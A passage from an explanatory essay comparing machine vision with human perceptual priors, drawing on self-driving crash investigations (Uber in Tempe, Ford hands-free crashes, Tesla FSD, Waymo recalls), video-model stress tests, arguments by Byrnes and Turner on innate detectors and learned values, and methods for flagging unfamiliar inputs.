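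A child's version of the diet comes from an inherited schedule of eye and brain development, not from a designer. This schedule changes what the child can learn from, much as a newborn's attraction to faces does. Natural selection may have favoured poor early sight because it helps learning, as Lukas Vogelsang's hypothesis might suggest, or poor early sight may just be a side effect of being born with an immature visual system. The diet's benefit to a network doesn't show which is true.

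An automatic search could show how much of the diet requires knowledge of infants. It would try many ways of degrading images and keep those that gave the best accuracy on ordinary photographs. It might well find something like the mildest diet, which raised accuracy by two points. It would not select the stronger diets, which brought shape bias closest to the human level, if they lowered that accuracy.

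## What does the gap mean for safety in unfamiliar conditions?

Labeling a cat with elephant skin as an elephant harms nobody, but a mistake can be dangerous when a system acts on its camera images, as a self-driving car does, and encounters something its training did not cover. Harm usually takes several steps. A cue that worked in training fails, and the system makes a mistake without indicating uncertainty. The person supervising it is not watching for that mistake because people would not expect it.

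The risk in any one scene is then a product:

P(harm) = P(unfamiliar) × P(error) × P(no warning) × P(supervisor misses it)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the system gets half of those wrong. If it gives no warning for 80 per cent of these errors, and the supervisor misses 30 per cent of the ones without a warning, 12 scenes in a million end in harm.

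The problem would hardly affect average accuracy. If the same system gets one familiar scene in 1,000 wrong, the unfamiliar scenes raise its overall error rate only from 0.100 to 0.105 per cent. Engineers could nearly halve that rate by improving performance on familiar scenes, without making the unfamiliar ones any safer. The errors also repeat across a fleet, because every car runs the same software.

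People supervising an automated system tend to do worse when failures are rare. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) discusses this effect, citing a laboratory study in which people briefly watched driving scenes. When only 1 per cent of the scenes contained a hazard, people missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57 per cent of trials. Someone supervising a system that seldom fails is in much the same position.

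### A pedestrian who kept changing category

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crossing. Its driving system is long obsolete, but NTSB investigators reconstructed the system's decisions in unusual detail.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
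| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her in good time, and the system tracked her until the crash. It never labelled her a pedestrian, but the more serious fault was in how it predicted her movement. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and in effect treated her as a new object, so it couldn't detect that she was moving across the road. Infants a few months old, by contrast, seem to expect an object to follow a continuous path.

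The planning software then made things worse. When it detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited one second before braking. Uber had designed this delay because it was worried about violent braking for false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the software began to slow the car gently. The human operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before.

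Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when it first classified her as a bicycle. Within the software's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. If the software had predicted her path correctly at that moment, that would probably have been enough to save her, even with the wrong label.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow maximum braking when a crash is unavoidable. The first change gave the system a simple rule about objects, which engineers could write in directly without collecting more pictures of people with bicycles.

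### A stationary car at 70 miles per hour

The NTSB's 2026 report covers two fatal crashes from 2024, in which Fords with hands-free steering and speed control hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph. In the Philadelphia crash, another car had just swerved around two cars stopped in the left lane. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the Ford's combined camera and radar data showed no vehicle ahead. At 0.4 seconds, they showed a stationary vehicle 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking required a confidence of 5. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked, and the drivers of both stationary cars died.

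This was mainly a failure of perception, because the planning software had almost nothing to act on. The camera system never detected a threat, so the NTSB thinks the late detection probably came from radar. The strict threshold for braking, however, was a planning decision, made for the same reason as Uber's one-second delay. Radar often picks up harmless stationary objects such as bridges, so manufacturers are reluctant to brake on a radar signal alone.

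An attentive driver has another cue, called looming, which is the growth of an object's image as it comes closer. If the object covers an angle θ and the distance to it shrinks at a steady speed, the time left before collision is approximately

t = θ / (rate at which θ grows)

The formula doesn't depend on the object's identity or size. At the Ford's speed, the image of a car 1.8 metres wide covers about 0.65 degrees when the car is five seconds away and grows by only 0.13 degrees per second. At one second away, it covers 3.3 degrees and grows by 3.3 degrees per second. Looming is therefore a weak cue until late in the approach, which helps to explain why people also find it hard to tell that a distant car has stopped.

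Sensitivity to looming may be an evolved prior. William Ball and Edward Tronick reported in 1971 that infants a few weeks old pulled their heads back from an expanding shadow, although later researchers suspected they were just following its upper edge. We can't tell from the crash records whether Ford's software measured looming, so we can't blame the crash on the lack of such a prior. The driver was also going 72 mph in a 45 mph zone and had probably been using her phone, and the NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit.

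This Ford model had done well in three organisations' automatic braking tests, which all included a stationary car but went no faster than about 50 mph. A good result is only weak evidence of how a system will perform at speeds, in lighting or in surroundings outside the tested range, just as the sample bound from learning theory doesn't apply to data from a different distribution.

### Cameras that do not register their own trouble

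The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating a more direct example of missing warnings in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and that a driver must supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions impairing its cameras, or gave no warning until just before impact. In several, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

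Someone dazzled by the sun usually knows it and can slow down, but a driver who relies on the software to report such trouble may not realise anything is wrong. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, raises the possibility that this happened to the drivers in the nine crashes. NHTSA also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

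We can't tell from nine crashes among about 2.4 million vehicles whether the system is worse than people in fog, because nobody has published how far either drives in it. Tesla's records may also have missed some crashes. According to the company's analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA had not yet decided whether there is a defect when it wrote the letter.

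### Lane changes that video models miss

Some developers now use vision-language models in research on driving and robots. The REVEAL tests, released in February 2026, include first-person driving clips in which a model has to detect whether the car changes lanes. People got all of a sample of 50 clips right. Models had F1 scores between 14 and 31 per cent, where

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of lane changes the model detects, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of changes it misses. A model that finds 4 of 20 lane changes and raises 2 false alarms scores 31 per cent. Most of the errors in REVEAL were misses, as would happen if the models predicted by default that a car stays in its lane.

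That assumption greatly lowers the F1 score. A model that answered "lane change" every time would score above 31 per cent if more than about 18 per cent of the clips contained one. A related test with six kinds of camera movement, such as zooming in or panning left, is a better sign of trouble. People got 98 per cent right, while the models scored between 14 and 24 per cent. Guessing would give 17 per cent.

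*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* also examines where one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, loses the information. Simple read-outs from its vision layers identified camera movement 39 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing among the four kinds used, and read-outs from later layers did no better. For whether a video ran forwards or backwards, where guessing gives 50 per cent, read-outs were right 73 per cent of the time in the vision layers but only 53 per cent near the end of the language layers. Retraining the language layers might therefore recover the direction of time, but it can't recover camera movement that the vision layers never represented.

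Another test covered most of each frame with black strips and uncovered different parts in turn, like the view of a cyclist passing behind railings. People kept nearly all their accuracy, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on questions about time fell from 74 to 8 per cent. When a still picture was cut into four pieces, the model got 40 per cent right if the pieces appeared one after another and 76 per cent if they appeared side by side, so the fragments' unfamiliar look can't fully explain its errors.

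All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. None of them was driving a car. Driving software measures the car's movement with other sensors, so it doesn't have to infer it from video.

### Robotaxis that crash less than people

A car can be safe without human vision. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, combines cameras with radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Lidar can register an obstacle even if no training image contained anything like it. The car in Tempe also had lidar, so the sensor is not enough without software that uses its data well.

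Waymo reports that its cars drove about 271 million miles without a human driver in five areas through June 2026. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off. Both figures count crashes regardless of fault. The 95 per cent reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Because these numbers are small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent.

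An earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers the first 56.7 million miles. It took Waymo's crashes from reports to NHTSA and compared them with human figures matched by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo reports a reduction of 92 per cent in crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent in those that injured cyclists. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a system without human perceptual priors must be dangerous to pedestrians.

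These rates cover only crashes in places where Waymo has chosen to operate. The human benchmarks on Waymo's safety page in early 2026 were for surface streets, so they are a poor guide to freeways. The human average includes drivers who are drunk or looking at a phone, so a self-driving car that monitors the road constantly can beat it even if its vision is worse than an alert person's. Crash rates also leave out dangerous mistakes that don't end in a crash.

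Waymo's cars have made several mistakes of that kind. The company recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after some of them drove into closed construction zones on freeways. According to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), the software reportedly could not recognise the zones or ramp closures, and every recalled vehicle had the fault. The problem persisted into November, when Waymo issued two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

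California barred Waymo's robotaxis from state freeways days before the November recalls, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries. The published accounts don't establish whether a car that fails to stay stopped for an officer misread the gesture or read it correctly and then planned badly.

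Companies can retrain or rewrite the software after each incident, which supplies the conflicting examples that ordinary driving lacks. In the zebra example, two striped leopards were enough for an ideal learner, but real corrections are less reliable. On 17 November 2025, Waymo finished installing a fix for cars that drove past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says that most of the reported incidents happened after that date, and that NHTSA began examining the fix in November 2026. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because nearly a year of driving followed the fix, but the fix clearly did not end the problem.

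The crash rates are strong evidence that extra sensors, constant attention and repeated correction can make a car safer than average drivers on city streets, whether or not it sees the way they do. They are much weaker evidence about safety in rare situations, and even in less rare ones such as construction zones.

### Inborn detectors and social motives

Engineers choose a robotaxi's aims, whereas animals have to develop many of their own. Inborn perceptual biases may influence what animals come to aim for. If so, a learned system without those biases might differ from people in what it aims for as well as in what it recognises.

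Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, develops this idea in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) and later essays. He divides the brain into a part that learns almost from scratch, including the cortex, and a part whose circuits the genome largely specifies, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. A motive such as compassion has to concern other people. But a child's concept of a person forms in the learning part, and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it.

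Byrnes proposes that crude inborn detectors bridge the gap. A detector beneath the cortex responds to something like a face or a human voice, and other circuits learn to predict that response from what the cortex is representing at the time. Eventually, just thinking of a friend in another room produces the response, and inborn social reactions can attach to it. The detector works like a rough labeller of training data, so it can be as unselective as a newborn's preference for top-heavy patterns and still work. Imprinting in chicks is a simple example.

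Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, starts from the same obstacle in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Locating the concept of a tree inside a trained network is hard even for researchers who can inspect every weight. It is harder still for the genome, which has to specify its circuits before the brain has learned anything. The genome therefore can't wire fear directly to the learned concept of death, but it can specify reactions to simple signals, such as the taste of sugar. Turner concludes that most human values must form indirectly, as simple reward circuits act on a brain that is learning about the world.

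The two arguments are partly compatible, since a face detector is the sort of simple circuit that Turner's argument allows. They differ more in emphasis, with Byrnes expecting quite specific inborn machinery behind social motives and Turner attributing more to learning.

Turner's argument is strongest if the place where a concept forms varies freely from brain to brain. However, face patches appear in much the same place in every normally raised monkey, so the genome may encode at least a rough location for some categories. That would help it refer to "face" but much less to "someone who has treated me unfairly". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that many human values are partly heritable, but genes could produce differences in values by adjusting the reward circuits, without referring to any learned concept.

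Byrnes's argument implies that raising a reward-learning system among people would not be enough to give it human social motives. Designers would have to supply a substitute for the detector, and an error in it could attach the motive to the wrong thing, as when a chick follows a cat. Turner's argument is more encouraging in one respect, because if people come to care about their families without any gene that refers to families, designers may not need to write human values into a system concept by concept. But the result would depend on which concepts the system has learned. If its concept of a person relied on clothing or skin texture, a learned concern for people might not extend to someone in an unfamiliar costume.

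Very little of this has been tested directly. The experiments on chicks, babies and monkeys measured looking, approach and brain activity, not concern for others. Pak's artificial chicks earned rewards for novelty and mostly failed to prefer their own object. This illustrates that motives matter, but the chicks had no social motive to study. Researchers could train two groups of simulated agents in the same surroundings, giving only one group a crude detector and a second circuit that learns to predict the detector's output. They could then compare how well each group's rewarded behaviour carries over to people of unfamiliar appearance. Today's language models differ because they learn much of their social behaviour by imitating human writing.

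### Testing before the road does

Tests with simplified stimuli can expose a dependence that ordinary tests miss. Han's network scored about the same on ordinary video with or without its filter for small movements, and the difference appeared only when it was tested on dots. A similar test of Uber's software would have changed an object's label but not its movement, then checked whether the predicted path changed. But someone has to think of the right test, and a failure on dots doesn't mean that a car will fail on the road.

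Error consistency helps to show whether a supervisor can anticipate a system's mistakes, but higher consistency can be less safe because the two miss more of the same hazards. If a driver and a car each miss 10 per cent of hazards, both will miss the same 1 per cent when their errors are unrelated and the same 10 per cent when their errors are identical. An attentive supervisor is most useful when the system fails on things that people find easy, but an inattentive one needs the system to fail where people expect trouble. Error consistency is also hard to measure for serious driving errors, because the measurement requires many errors and serious ones are rare.

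A system could also abstain, which means declining to answer or handing over control when its input is unfamiliar. The simplest method is to abstain when the model's confidence is low. But a classifier's probabilities add up to 1 over the categories it knows, so a picture of something else can still get a probability close to 1 for one of them. Another method measures how far a picture's features z lie from the average features μ of the training pictures in a category:

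D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ describes how the features normally vary, so a difference counts for more in a direction where training pictures hardly vary. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the average.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) compared methods for flagging unfamiliar pictures, using pictures with large, visible alterations chosen so that a network would keep its original, correct answer. The network remained almost completely confident. A second network, which was not used to choose the alterations, recognised only about half of the most heavily altered small photographs, and five people in a pilot study also did worse than the first network. Methods based on confidence flagged none of the altered pictures. The distance measure flagged all of them, but it failed too when the alterations were chosen to fool it as well. Although these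 pictures are far more contrived than fog or glare, and the network's answers were right, the results show that high confidence is not evidence that a picture is familiar.

False alarms are the practical obstacle. Borji set the threshold so that 5 per cent of ordinary pictures would trigger an alarm. At that rate, a car that checked ten pictures a second would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but make the car miss more of the real cases, the same trade-off that lay behind Uber's delayed braking and Ford's demand for high confidence.

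Language-based models often fail to abstain even when there is nothing to see. REVEAL includes questions about completely black videos, with an option to say that the answer can't be determined. People always chose that option, while the models chose it between 9 and 57 per cent of the time.

A chatbot can say that it doesn't know, but an unsure car at 70 mph still has to act. It can hand over to a driver, who needs time to look up and understand the situation, or it can slow down and pull over if there is room. Stopping in its lane may be the worst choice, because another car may not detect it, just as the Ford in Philadelphia failed to detect a stationary car in a fast lane.
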